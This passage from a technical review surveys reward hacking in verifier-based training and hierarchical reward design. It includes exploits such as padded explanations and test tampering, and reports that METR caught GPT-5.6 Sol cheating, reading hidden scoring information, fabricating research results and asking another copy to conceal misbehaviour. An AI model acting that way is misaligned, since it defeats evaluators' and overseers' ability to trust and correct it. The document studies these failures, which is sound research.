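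The other usual protection is a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, but the researchers set it to zero for their main model. They did check how well the reward model separates accepted from rejected answers. In the median group, it ranked a random accepted answer above a random rejected one 92% of the time, but in 13.7% of groups it was close to guessing. The check requires groups with both kinds of answer, so it provides no direct evidence about groups in which every answer fails.

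A designer could give such groups no reward, as training on a verifier alone does. That is safe but discards the hardest problems. Keeping the advantages small is a compromise. People could also check a sample of the rejected answers that the reward model ranks highly, to see whether it is finding near misses or being exploited.

### Verifiers that accept wrong answers

A gate also depends on the verifier accepting only correct answers. With $\beta=0.05$, HERO gives a wrong answer that the verifier accepts a reward of at least 0.95, however low the reward model scores it. The best mathematics verifier in the comparison accepted no wrong answers, but few other tasks have verifiers that good.

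*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task in which the true reward can be computed exactly. A set of rules decides whether to allow or block an action, based on ten features such as the user's role and the tool requested. The language model states the decision and cites the features responsible. There are only 124,416 possible situations, so a program can work out which features determine each decision. The true reward combines precision (the share of cited features that matter) with recall (the share of a sufficient set of features that the model cites).

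The researchers then trained a 4-billion-parameter model on deliberately weakened verifiers, while also scoring every answer with the exact verifier. The model's true score was 0.731 before this training.

| Verifier used in training | Its final score | True score |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | same as true score | 0.871 |
| Checks only the decision | 1.000 | 0.714 |
| Checks whether the cited features are enough to fix the decision | 0.940 | 0.667 |
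| Checks recall but not precision | 0.974 | 0.692 |

The models trained on the last two verifiers learned to cite too many features. If three features determine a decision and the model cites those three and five others, recall is 1 but precision is 3/8, so the F1 score is 0.55. A verifier that ignores precision still gives this answer the full reward.

The verifier that checked only the decision did little damage but provided almost no training signal. Nearly every answer had the right decision, so all the advantages were zero on 137 of 150 steps.

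Arunkumar and colleagues could partly predict these outcomes before training. They wrote test explanations of known quality, some accurate and some padded, and measured how often each verifier preferred the worse of two. This error rate was 50%, the same as guessing, for the verifier that checked only the decision, and 21% for the one that checked sufficiency. A verifier that only confused a few similar features had a 3% error rate, and models trained on it improved to 0.844 and 0.806. Training on the sufficiency verifier gave a lower true score than training on the exact one in all ten repeat runs with other models and settings, but the size of the difference varied and was clearly beyond chance in only seven.

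Designers could run the same test on a combined reward. They would still have to think of padding in order to include padded explanations.

### What the training record cannot reveal

Once training has started, a rising pass rate does not show whether the model is improving. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, write $p$ for the share of answers that the verifier accepts and $q$ for the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If the verifier never rejects a correct answer, the share of correct answers is

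$$p\,(1-q)$$

If $p$ rises from 0.8 to 0.9 while $q$ rises from 0.1 to 0.3, the reward goes up and correctness falls from 0.72 to 0.63.

They prove that no monitor can detect this from the training record alone, even if the record includes every prompt, answer, verdict and gradient. Suppose the verifier accepts two different answers to a question and only one is correct. Training would produce the same record if the other one were correct, because the verifier's verdicts would be the same. For the same reason, no adjustment based only on the record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without risking correct answers. A penalty for straying from a reference policy has this limitation too, though it may still help in practice.

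The designer therefore needs information about correctness from another source. A reward model can provide some, but the one in HERO learned from answers that a program had checked, so it may share the verifier's blind spots. Moya and colleagues use audits, in which someone establishes whether an accepted answer is really correct. Let $g$ be the direction in which training changes the model to raise the pass rate, and let $h$ be the probability that the model produces one of the errors found by audits. They add to each update the correction

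$$u = -\lambda\left(\nabla h - \frac{g\cdot\nabla h}{\lVert g\rVert^2}\,g\right)$$

The first term lowers the probability of the known errors. The second removes any part of the correction that would change how fast the pass rate rises. For a small step, accepted correct answers must then replace any accepted errors that the correction removes.

This method was tested on a small language model that had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and every prompt contained a hint that was right about those two and wrong about the others. With ordinary GRPO, 99.4% of answers to test prompts passed the verifier, but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when every accepted answer was audited, and 95.2% when a random quarter of them were.

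The exploit in this experiment is unusually easy to find, since the hint supplies it and earlier training had taught the model to use it. The experiment also has only one kind of error, so any audited error is a good guide to the rest. The theorem requires audits to cover every error the model produces, so a model with many rare exploits would probably need more audits than this one did.

### Exploits that work on many prompts

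Whether training spreads an exploit may depend on how many prompts the exploit works on. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) starts with a case in which the exploit would not spread. If training reached the exact optimum of the verifier's reward minus a KL penalty, any two accepted answers to a prompt would keep the relative odds they had under the reference policy. Training would filter out rejected answers, but the share of wrong answers among accepted answers would stay the same for each prompt.

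Real training updates the model in small steps, and all prompts share the same parameters. When one prompt's verifier accepts a wrong answer, the update makes the model more likely to give that answer to other prompts too, and a rejection makes it less likely to. An exploit should therefore spread if most prompts' verifiers accept it and tend to disappear if few do.

Li and colleagues tested this on 64 single-digit multiplications with a 101,706-parameter model. For each problem, the verifier accepted the correct product and one wrong answer, and they varied how many problems had the same wrong answer. Before reinforcement learning, 12.8% of accepted answers were wrong. Training reduced this to 2.5% when every problem had a different wrong answer. When all 64 had the same one, the figure after training averaged 16.0%, but it varied widely between runs. When each problem had its own copy of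 the model, the result no longer depended on how many problems had the same wrong answer, which supports the explanation.

The direction of the change also depended on the training settings. With a learning rate three times as high, the shared exploit spread strongly in all ten runs. At the two highest learning rates, exploits spread even when they worked on only one problem.

In another test, the researchers gave the verifier both kinds of error and then repaired either the shared exploit or the scattered errors. Both repairs removed the same number of wrongly accepted answers, so they would look equally good by error count. Removing the shared exploit led to 98.7% accuracy, while removing the scattered errors led to 90.9%. At the higher learning rate, the gap grew from 8 to 38 points.

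This is a reason to repair exploits that work on many prompts before fixing isolated mistakes. The evidence comes from a toy model that the researchers trained to give wrong answers, and nobody has yet measured the effect in a full-sized language model. But many exploits of code verifiers, such as tampering with the tests, would work on nearly every problem.

### Paying for claims that nobody can check

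Some rewards have to pay for an answer that the verifier cannot confirm. A test can prove that a program has a bug, but passing every test does not prove that it is correct. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, study a reward that pays $b$ whenever the model calls a program correct and $r$ when it calls the program buggy and supplies an input that exposes the bug. On a buggy program, "correct" always pays $b$, while an honest attempt pays $r$ only if the input works. If that happens with probability $p$, honesty pays better when

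$$\frac{p\,r}{b} > 1$$

One of their models produced a working input 73.5% of the time, so $r$ had to be at least 1.36 times $b$. Across two code models, logic puzzles and school mathematics, no run that started above the threshold ended with the model bluffing nearly all the time, but most runs that started well below it did. Some runs that started slightly below the threshold recovered because the model became better at finding bugs before it stopped looking for them. When the researchers rewarded the honest answer at random, keeping the initial average reward the same, every run below the threshold collapsed.

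Raising $r$ much further caused the opposite error. At $pr/b=3$, the two code models labeled only 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct. The right range for $r$ therefore depends on the model's ability and shifts as the model learns. The same problem can arise when a composite reward gives partial credit for a well-formed answer that fails the check.

### Exploits in frontier models

Large commercial models also exploit scoring programs. In June, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks (METR, 2026). METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. Using its standard testing setup, it detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had evaluated. In some cases, the model obtained hidden information about how the task would be scored.

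The cheating made it impossible to measure the model's ability reliably. METR estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how many hours a skilled person would need. Its estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR discarded those attempts, and over 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considers none of these figures robust. OpenAI also acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results" in its report on the model, as quoted by R&D World.

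These observations come from tests of the model's behaviour, so they don't show which rewards OpenAI used or whether the model learned to cheat from a faulty verifier. METR also notes that the wording of its prompts and tasks may have affected how often the model cheated. The observations do show that OpenAI had not trained the behaviour out before release.

Penalising detected cheating more heavily could also teach a model to avoid detection. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating was fairly overt and that OpenAI had reported incidents from its internal use of the model. METR would be more worried by a future model that showed much less misbehaviour, because it might have learned to hide it. In the incidents OpenAI shared, GPT-5.6 Sol had already tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

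## Dividing a task into skills with their own rewards

Every reward so far has covered a whole task. A designer can also divide the task into skills, such as climbing a staircase or picking up an egg, and give each skill its own reward. A separate policy then decides which skill to use next. Researchers call this hierarchical reinforcement learning, and they call an agent without skills flat.

### Options and the policy that chooses them

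The usual formal version of a skill is an option, which has three parts:

- **A start rule** $I(s)$, which is 1 in states where the skill may begin and 0 elsewhere.
- **A sub-policy** $\pi(a\mid s)$, which selects actions while the skill is running.
- **A stop rule** $\beta(s)$, which is 1 in states where the skill ends and 0 elsewhere.

A higher-level policy picks an option that can start in the current state. The option's sub-policy then selects every action until its stop rule applies, and the higher-level policy picks again.

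For the chooser, a whole skill counts as one action. If skill $o$ starts in state $s$ at time $t$ and runs for $k$ steps, its reward is

$$r_{\text{opt}}(s,o)=\mathbb E\left[\sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma^{i-1}r_{t+i}\right]$$

The chooser multiplies later rewards by $\gamma^k$, so it discounts them more after a long skill than after a short one. A program that discounts once per skill instead of once per step can worsen the effect of a bad reward. On the race track with the checkpoint bonus, suppose one skill drives a 5-step lap and another drives the 20 steps to the finish. With the correct discounting, endless laps are worth 19.4 and finishing is worth 8.2. With one discount per skill, they are worth 99 and 9.9.

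### Where a hierarchy could help, and how it could fail

Rewards for small tasks are easier to write and check. Suppose the race-track designer creates one skill for reaching the checkpoint and one for reaching the finish. The checkpoint skill receives a reward of 1 on arrival and then stops, so its discounted return is at most $0.99^5\approx 0.95$ each time it runs, and circling adds nothing. People can also follow an agent's decisions more easily when they are listed as skills. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), an overview of hierarchical methods, compares "reach the stairs" with a list of forces at a robot's joints.

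But a short reward can still be wrong. The StarCraft agents that were rewarded for damage let enemy shields recover so that they could shoot them down again. A designer might write the same reward for a fighting skill, and every task that reused the skill would then inherit the error.

A hierarchy also separates preferences about how to act from preferences about what to do next. A designer can put the requirement to carry eggs carefully in the reward for a robot's carrying skill, and the requirement to fetch eggs before apples in the reward for the chooser. This separation depends on the stop rule, because the chooser has no influence while a skill is running. If the checkpoint skill stops only when the car leaves the side loop, the car can circle inside the skill for a return of 19.4, and the chooser never selects another skill. A skill can also stop too early. If the carrying skill ends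 when the robot reaches the sink, instead of when the egg is in the sink, the next skill starts with the egg still in the gripper.

A fixed set of skills limits what the policy that chooses among them can exploit. If a car can only drive to the finish or park, no reward will make it circle. Skalse and colleagues proved that some safe proxy exists for any finite set of policies with different behaviour. However, that set can be large, since ten choices among five skills already allow 9.8 million sequences. If the choosing policy's probabilities can be adjusted continuously, it can also change its behaviour in the small ways that make nearly every proxy hackable.

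Harmless skills can combine into a harmful sequence. Suppose a household robot can turn on the stove, wipe the counter and leave the kitchen. Each skill is safe in a sensible context. A designer who tests them one at a time will find nothing wrong, even though the robot can turn on the stove and then leave it unattended.

The restriction also rules out some good behaviour. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues give the example of a door that sticks and needs an unusual push and jiggle. A robot with a rigid door-opening skill may never get through, while a flat agent could in principle learn the movement.

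### One reward for each level

In most reward design, a person or a language model writes a single function of state and action. Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, propose writing two:

$$r_{\text{skill}}(s,o,a)=r_{\text{done}}(s,o,a)+r_{\text{manner}}(s,o,a)$$

$$r_{\text{chooser}}(o^-,s,o)=r_{\text{opt}}(s,o)+r_{\text{order}}(o^-,s,o)$$

The low-level reward $r_{\text{skill}}$ trains the skills. It combines $r_{\text{done}}$, which rewards completing the current skill $o$, with $r_{\text{manner}}$, which encodes preferences about how to carry it out. The high-level reward $r_{\text{chooser}}$ trains the chooser. It combines the task reward with $r_{\text{order}}$, which encodes preferences about which skill should follow the previous one, $o^-$.

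They prove that the pair can express preferences that a flat reward $r(s,a)$ cannot. Suppose a robot delivers food and medicine to the same depot, and the designer wants it to deliver everything of one type before switching. After either kind of delivery, the robot may be in exactly the same state. A flat reward must then give the same value to fetching more food, whichever item the robot has just delivered. The two-level reward can set

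$$r_{\text{order}}(\text{food},s,\text{food})>r_{\text{order}}(\text{food},s,\text{medicine})$$

and the reverse after a delivery of medicine. The proof for low-level preferences is similar. If the robot should avoid a stool only while fetching eggs, a flat reward cannot tell which errand the robot is on, unless the state reveals it.

The proof depends on what the state includes. If the designer adds the previous and current skills to the state, a flat reward can distinguish the same cases, just as adding a record of earlier laps makes it possible to reward the checkpoint only once. The high-level reward also depends on only one earlier skill. It can penalise leaving the kitchen straight after turning on the stove, but if the state doesn't include whether the stove is on, the robot can avoid the penalty by wiping the counter before leaving.

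The separation has a drawback that the proof doesn't cover. The chooser's reward does not include $r_{\text{manner}}$, so penalties within a skill do not affect which skill it picks. If every route to the food crosses a hazard and the medicine is safe to reach, the chooser's reward does not favor the medicine for being safer. A flat preference reward applied to both levels does not have this problem.

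### Reward machines

Designers can also specify by hand how the reward depends on past events. A reward machine is a small set of states, with rules for which events move it from one state to another and a reward for each move. For the race track, the machine starts in a state called "not yet passed". Passing the checkpoint gives a reward of 1 and moves the machine to "passed", where further visits give no reward. Crossing the line gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode from either state. An agent that can see the machine's state gets the most reward by driving one lap and then finishing.

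Qian and colleagues point out that work on reward machines has mainly aimed to speed up learning by showing the agent the structure of the task, and that nobody has established how easily people can specify reward machines. A reward machine is also only as reliable as the program that detects its events. If one had rewarded the agent for finding NetHack's oracle, a hallucinated oracle would also have triggered the reward.

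### Testing the two-level reward

Qian and colleagues' system, L2HR, uses GPT-4o to write both preference rewards as programs from a plain-language description. It generates eight candidates for the low-level reward and discards any with invalid code. It then trains skills on the rest and keeps the skills that still complete their subtasks. The same process produces a high-level reward and a chooser that uses these skills. Qian and colleagues ran the whole procedure three times, producing 24 candidates per setting.

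The experiments used three simulated tasks. In the rescue task, a robot delivers food and medicine as described above, and must avoid hazardous areas while carrying anything. In the household task, it moves apples and eggs to a sink, alternating between the two, and stays away from a stool while handling eggs. In the cooking task, it makes a salad and must chop the vegetables in a given order. The cooking skills were already written, so only the order mattered.

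The table shows the share of policies that followed the order preference perfectly. For rewards written by GPT-4o, it includes only those that led to a completed task.

| Task | GPT-4o, flat | GPT-4o, two-level | Expert, flat | Expert, two-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue | 12.5% | 76.9% | 0% | 100% |
| Household | 0% | 87.5% | 0% | 100% |
| Cooking | 10% | 92.9% | 100% | 100% |

For each preference, the researchers scored the policies with hand-written rewards that GPT-4o never saw, so the results directly measure how well each kind of reward captured a known goal. The results do not compare flat and hierarchical agents, because every agent had the same skills and a chooser and differed only in the form of its preference reward.

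The results for expert-written rewards support the proof. Even an expert's flat reward failed in the rescue and household tasks, where the order depends on the previous skill. In the cooking task, where the state contains enough information, an expert's flat reward worked perfectly. GPT-4o wrote only one successful flat reward for that task, because the program had to work out from coordinates whether the robot was chopping an onion. With skills available, the program could check which skill was running.

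The stool preference shows that adding a badly written reward can make agents perform worse. On a scale where 0 is perfect, agents with no preference reward scored −23.4. With GPT-4o's flat rewards they scored −35.2, because those rewards penalised being near the stool only when the agent picked something up or put it down, not on the way. With GPT-4o's two-level rewards they scored −3.8.

Some of the two-level reward's advantage may come from the instructions. GPT-4o received separate preferences about order and execution for the two-level reward, but a single combined description for the flat reward. A person had therefore already partly divided the problem in the two-level case.

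Thirty people, 15 per task, also rated videos of the agents from 1 to 5. Agents with two-level rewards averaged 4.76 for following the required order in the rescue task and 4.47 in the cooking task, compared with 2.42 and 1.70 for agents with flat rewards. Both kinds of agent received similar ratings for avoiding hazards, as we would expect, since the state shows whether the robot is carrying anything.

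### Human feedback that selects the skills

L2HR starts from a list of predefined skills. A program can also extract skills from recordings, but it will then copy whatever they contain, including bad behaviour. *Skill Preferences* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2021) uses human feedback to decide which behaviour becomes a skill.

Their method, SkiP, cuts recordings of a robot arm into stretches of ten actions. One neural network compresses each stretch into a short list of numbers, $z$, and a second network turns $z$ and the starting state back into ten actions. Each value of $z$ is a skill. Before training these networks, people label a sample of the recordings as good or bad, and a classifier learns to predict the probability $P_\psi(\tau)$ that a recording $\tau$ is good. The networks then maximise

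$$\mathbb E_\tau\big[P_\psi(\tau)\,(L_{\text{rec}}+L_{\text{reg}})\big]$$

where $L_{\text{rec}}$ is higher when the second network reproduces the actions accurately, and $L_{\text{reg}}$ keeps the values of $z$ close to a standard normal distribution. The experiments used 601 expert recordings and 601 of random movements. Without labels, random movements would have half the influence on the skills. If the classifier gives experts 0.95 and random movements 0.05, their share falls to 5%.

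In a second phase, the agent learns which skills to use for a particular task. A labeller compares two sequences of five skills each, and a reward model $\hat R(s,z)$ learns from the comparisons with the Bradley-Terry formula. Each comparison covers 50 actions, but the reward model scores only five choices in each sequence.

Wang and colleagues tested SkiP on six tasks in a simulated kitchen, each with one to three steps, such as opening a microwave and moving a kettle. The agent used 120 labels for choosing skills and, for most tasks, 300 to 1,000 comparisons. On five of the six tasks, it matched a method that had only expert recordings and the true reward. Without labels in the first phase, it solved none of the tasks. A flat agent that learned from preferences between sequences of single actions did worse than SkiP, even though it had first learned to imitate the expert recordings.

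A program supplied all the labels. The first phase was easy because the bad recordings were random, so the program only had to tell purposeful movement from noise. It would have labelled a smooth, competent movement as good even if the movement endangered someone. Wang and colleagues measured only task success, so their results show that feedback helped the agent learn but not that it reduced reward hacking.

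Each of SkiP's skills stops after ten actions. The second network chooses all ten from the starting state, so if the arm knocks over the kettle on the third action, it still carries out the remaining seven. The finite-policy theorem does not apply, because $z$ can take infinitely many values. The skills do keep the agent close to behaviour from approved recordings, which resembles anchoring it to a reference policy.

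### Building NetHack skills from descriptions

Klissarov, Henaff and colleagues (2024), in *MaestroMotif*, combine rewards learned from preferences with rules written as code. They extend Motif, which rewarded NetHack agents according to a language model's preferences. Where Motif learned one reward for playing well in general, MaestroMotif learns a separate one for each of five skills:

- The **Discoverer** explores the current level, collects items and fights.
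- The **Descender** looks for stairs and goes down.
- The **Ascender** looks for stairs and goes up.
- The **Merchant** deals with shopkeepers.
- The **Worshipper** uses altars to find out whether items carry a curse.

The designer describes each skill in a sentence or two, and the system then works through four phases.

**Learning the rewards.** For each skill, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 compares pairs of moments from recorded games, and Motif's method turns the resulting preferences into a reward. The language model receives the game's messages, the player's statistics and how those statistics have changed over the last 100 steps. The changes help distinguish a player who has just become hungry from one who was about to faint and has recovered.

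A larger, 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 writes the skills' start and stop rules as Python programs. The Merchant can start only near a shopkeeper, and the Worshipper only near an altar. The other three skills can start anywhere. If a shopkeeper or altar comes into range, whatever skill is running must stop.

The larger model also writes a program that chooses which skill to practise during training. The program alternates between exploring levels and moving up or down, and switches to the Merchant or Worshipper skills when possible.

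The agent plays the game while the program switches between skills, and each skill trains on its own reward. A single neural network runs all five skills, with an extra input that indicates the current one.

Once the skills exist, a user can describe a new task in ordinary language. The larger model writes a new chooser program for the task, tests it on a simulated sequence of events and revises it up to three times. The agent then attempts the task without further training.

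### Errors that remain in the descriptions and rules

The descriptions guard against bad behaviour that the designers expected. The Merchant is told not to steal, and the prompt for every skill forbids angering the player's god. The Ascender's description seems risky because it says to dislike staying on a level "no matter the consequences", which could reward a badly wounded player for pressing on. The skill's stop rule limits the damage, but Klissarov and colleagues do not measure whether the skill became reckless.

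The stop rule may also be flawed, because it makes the Descender hand over to the Worshipper even when the player is running past an altar to escape a monster. The start rules identify shopkeepers and altars by their symbols on the screen, so a hallucinating player could start the Merchant in front of some other creature, for much the same reason that Motif's agents could pass the check for the oracle.

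The choosers can also be wrong. In one task, the agent must enter the Gnomish Mines, a side branch of the dungeon, and eat there after becoming hungry. It must then reach the Delphi, the oracle's level. Klissarov and colleagues' published program runs the Discoverer twice in the Mines and marks the food as eaten as soon as the second run starts, without checking whether the player was hungry or ate anything. The benchmark presumably tests for the meal separately, in which case the mistake would lower the success rate.

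### Scores against agents without skills

Klissarov and colleagues compared MaestroMotif with four other approaches. Motif trained a flat agent for each task on rewards from a language model. A second flat agent trained on the true task reward plus the game score. A third flat agent trained on a reward for how closely the game matched the task description, as measured by a text-encoding network. The last approach used a language model to choose actions directly. The first three rows of the table show success rates for reaching a place, and the other rows show average counts.

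| Task | MaestroMotif | Motif | True task reward and score | Text similarity | Language model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gnomish Mines | 46% | 9% | 3.2% | 3% | 0.1% |
| Delphi | 29% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Minetown, deeper in the Mines | 7.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Shop transactions | 0.66 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Items with price identified | 0.47 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Items checked for curses | 1.60 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

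On three tasks that each combined several goals, MaestroMotif succeeded in 24.8%, 7.1% and 7.9% of games. Motif, the text-similarity agent and the language model alone never succeeded. Neither Motif nor the language model improved much when given all the descriptions that MaestroMotif receives and the program for its chooser, so a good plan was not enough without skills that could carry it out.

These large improvements in performance don't show that a hierarchy makes a reward safer. The flat agent in the fourth column trained partly on the true task reward and still failed almost completely. Its main difficulty was probably that it rarely reached a place where it could earn that reward.

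Agents trained to maximise the game score earned many points but rarely did any of these tasks, so the score is a poor proxy for progress and an example of misspecification. Klissarov and colleagues did not train MaestroMotif or any other hierarchical agent on the score, so we cannot tell whether skills would have protected an agent from this problem.

The Delphi task also avoids the loophole in the earlier oracle task. The agent has to reach a particular level of the dungeon, and hallucinating an oracle does not change which level the agent is on. Redefining the goal improved the success test, and a designer could do the same for a flat agent.

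### Why the skills had to train together

When the agent practised the skills in separate episodes, it failed to learn most of them, and the results were much worse than when it switched between skills within a game. The Merchant skill, for example, requires a shop, and an agent that cannot yet explore or use stairs seldom finds one. When the agent trained the skills together, the simple ones improved first and let it reach places where it could practise the others.

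Performance collapsed when each skill had its own output layer in the network. The researchers suspect that the skills interfered with one another because the agent used them at very different rates. The Discoverer, for example, ran almost 50 times as often as the Worshipper. Performance also fell to about 30% of its full level when the language model judged the game's messages without the player's statistics.

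These results suggest that designers may not be able to check each skill by itself. A skill's behaviour depends on the situations it trained in, and the other skills and the chooser determine those situations. If a designer later changes the Descender, the Merchant may start in shops unlike those it trained in, even though its own reward hasn't changed.

### A bonus for using a skill

In language models, a skill can be a piece of advice. *ARISE* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to solve mathematics problems while it builds a library of notes, each up to 220 characters long. A note might recommend writing both sides of an equation as powers of the same base. The notes are not options in the strict sense, because they have no sub-policies. The same model writes the notes, selects them and solves the problems.

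Before answering a question, the model calculates the probability of each of ten active notes' text given that question. The program turns these scores into shares that add up to 1. If the largest share is at least 0.35, the program adds a note to the prompt, usually the one with the highest score. Otherwise, the model answers without a note. After a group of eight attempts, the model summarises up to two successful solutions as a new note.

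For the first 500 training steps, a correct answer earns 1. After that, the reward is:

| Answer | Without a note | With a note |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Correct | 1 | 2 |

Because the bonus requires a correct answer, the model cannot earn it by using notes in wrong answers. This works like the gates that keep rejected answers below accepted ones. But the reward can still favour a note that makes the model less accurate. If the model solves a type of problem 90% of the time unaided and 50% of the time with a note, its average reward is 0.9 without the note and 1.0 with it. In general, using a note pays whenever

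$$2\,p_{\text{note}}>p_{\text{unaided}}$$

If correctness is the true reward, this proxy is misspecified whenever such notes are available. A bonus of 0.1 would allow a much smaller loss of accuracy, since the note would have to preserve at least 91% of the unaided accuracy.

Training can also make correct answers less likely. Suppose a group contains four correct answers with a note, two correct answers without one and two wrong answers. The average reward is 1.25, so the correct answers without a note are below average. Their advantage, after dividing by the standard deviation, is −0.30, so training discourages them. With a plain reward of 1 for correctness, their advantage would be +0.58. Li, Miao and colleagues describe this effect and regard it as a useful incentive to adopt skills.

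However, their published procedure seems to rule out such mixed groups. Whether a question gets a note depends only on the question and the library, so either all eight attempts should have a note or none should. If all of them do, every correct answer gets a reward of 2 instead of 1. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation then cancels the doubling, so the bonus doesn't affect the advantages.

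Yet the researchers report that removing the bonus reduced the use of notes from 73% to 31% and accuracy on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems, from 28.0% to 25.7%. Their program presumably differs from the description, perhaps by checking separately for each attempt whether the model has used a note.

The accuracy figures need some caution too. The main results list the same full system at 26.8% on Omni-MATH, not 28.0%, a difference about half the size of the bonus's reported effect. Ordinary GRPO scored 23.9%. The paper also reports that ARISE beat every baseline on every benchmark with this model, but its table shows one baseline slightly ahead on geometry and on one of the competition tests.

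ARISE also keeps a running score for each note, based on the rewards that follow its use, and retires notes with low scores. A note that the model tends to pick for easy problems will get a high score even if it doesn't help. Li, Miao and colleagues acknowledge this and also estimate how much each note improves the results, but they use this estimate for monitoring, not for deciding which notes to keep.

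### Balancing a skill's reward against the task's

A skill can be trained on its own reward, the environment's reward or a mixture of the two. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues list how to combine rewards as one of the challenges of discovering skills.

Suppose a door-opening skill earns 1 when the door is open and then stops. The robot can turn the handle and open the door in 6 steps, or break the door in 2. With a discount factor of 0.99, breaking the door earns 0.98 and using the handle earns 0.94, so a skill trained only on its own reward learns to break doors. The environment's reward subtracts 5 for a broken door. If the designer adds this reward to the skill's own with weight $w$, using the handle earns more once $w$ exceeds about 0.008.

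Suppose the environment also gives a reward of 10 for a delivery that the robot can make in 20 steps without opening the door. That delivery adds $8.2w$ to the skill's return, so the robot makes it and leaves the door closed if $w$ is above about 0.115. The robot gets more reward on this task, but the designer no longer has a door-opening skill to use in other tasks. The acceptable range for $w$ depends on the distances, so a single weight may be too small in one building and too large in another.

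Qian and colleagues' method uses the task reward to train the policy that chooses among skills, but not the skills themselves. GPT-4o receives the approximate size of the task reward so that its preference rewards are on a similar scale. Even so, the order preference in the household task was so sensitive to scale that the researchers had to tell GPT-4o how long a typical skill lasts.

MaestroMotif drops the environment's reward, which removes one setting that Motif's designers had to tune. Its chooser is a program that isn't trained on any reward. Klissarov and colleagues suggest that a chooser that adapts through experience might be more robust, and ask what reward it should optimise. They mention that a reward for each task could be learned from a language model's preferences. The chooser would then be optimising a learned reward, with the errors such rewards usually have.

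### The same wrong reward with and without skills

None of these experiments trains a flat agent and a hierarchical agent on the same wrong reward, which would directly test whether dividing a task reduces reward hacking. We can, however, calculate what should happen on the race track with the checkpoint bonus.

| What the agent can choose | Best choice under the proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|
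| Any action (flat agent) | Circle forever | 0 |
| Drive one lap, or drive to the finish | Repeat the lap forever | 0 |
| Drive to the finish, or park | Finish | 8.2 |
| Drive one lap and then finish, or park | Lap, then finish | 7.8 |

In the second row, having skills makes no difference because the chooser can rebuild the exploit by repeating one skill. In the last two rows, the agent can't carry out the exploit because no available sequence of skills circles more than once. To prevent the exploit this way, the designer has to know enough about it to exclude it, or happen to choose skills that rule it out.

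A larger experiment could use Pan and colleagues' traffic simulation, with average speed as the proxy. Researchers could train driving skills on recordings of ordinary traffic, freeze them, and let a chooser optimise the proxy. They would also need a flat agent with a penalty for straying from a reference policy based on the same recordings, to separate the effect of the skills from that of the recordings.

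The choice of skills would matter there too. A car on a ramp must be able to wait for a gap, so any reasonable set would include a waiting skill. A chooser that repeatedly picked this skill would keep the car on the ramp, which is the same exploit that the large flat networks learned.
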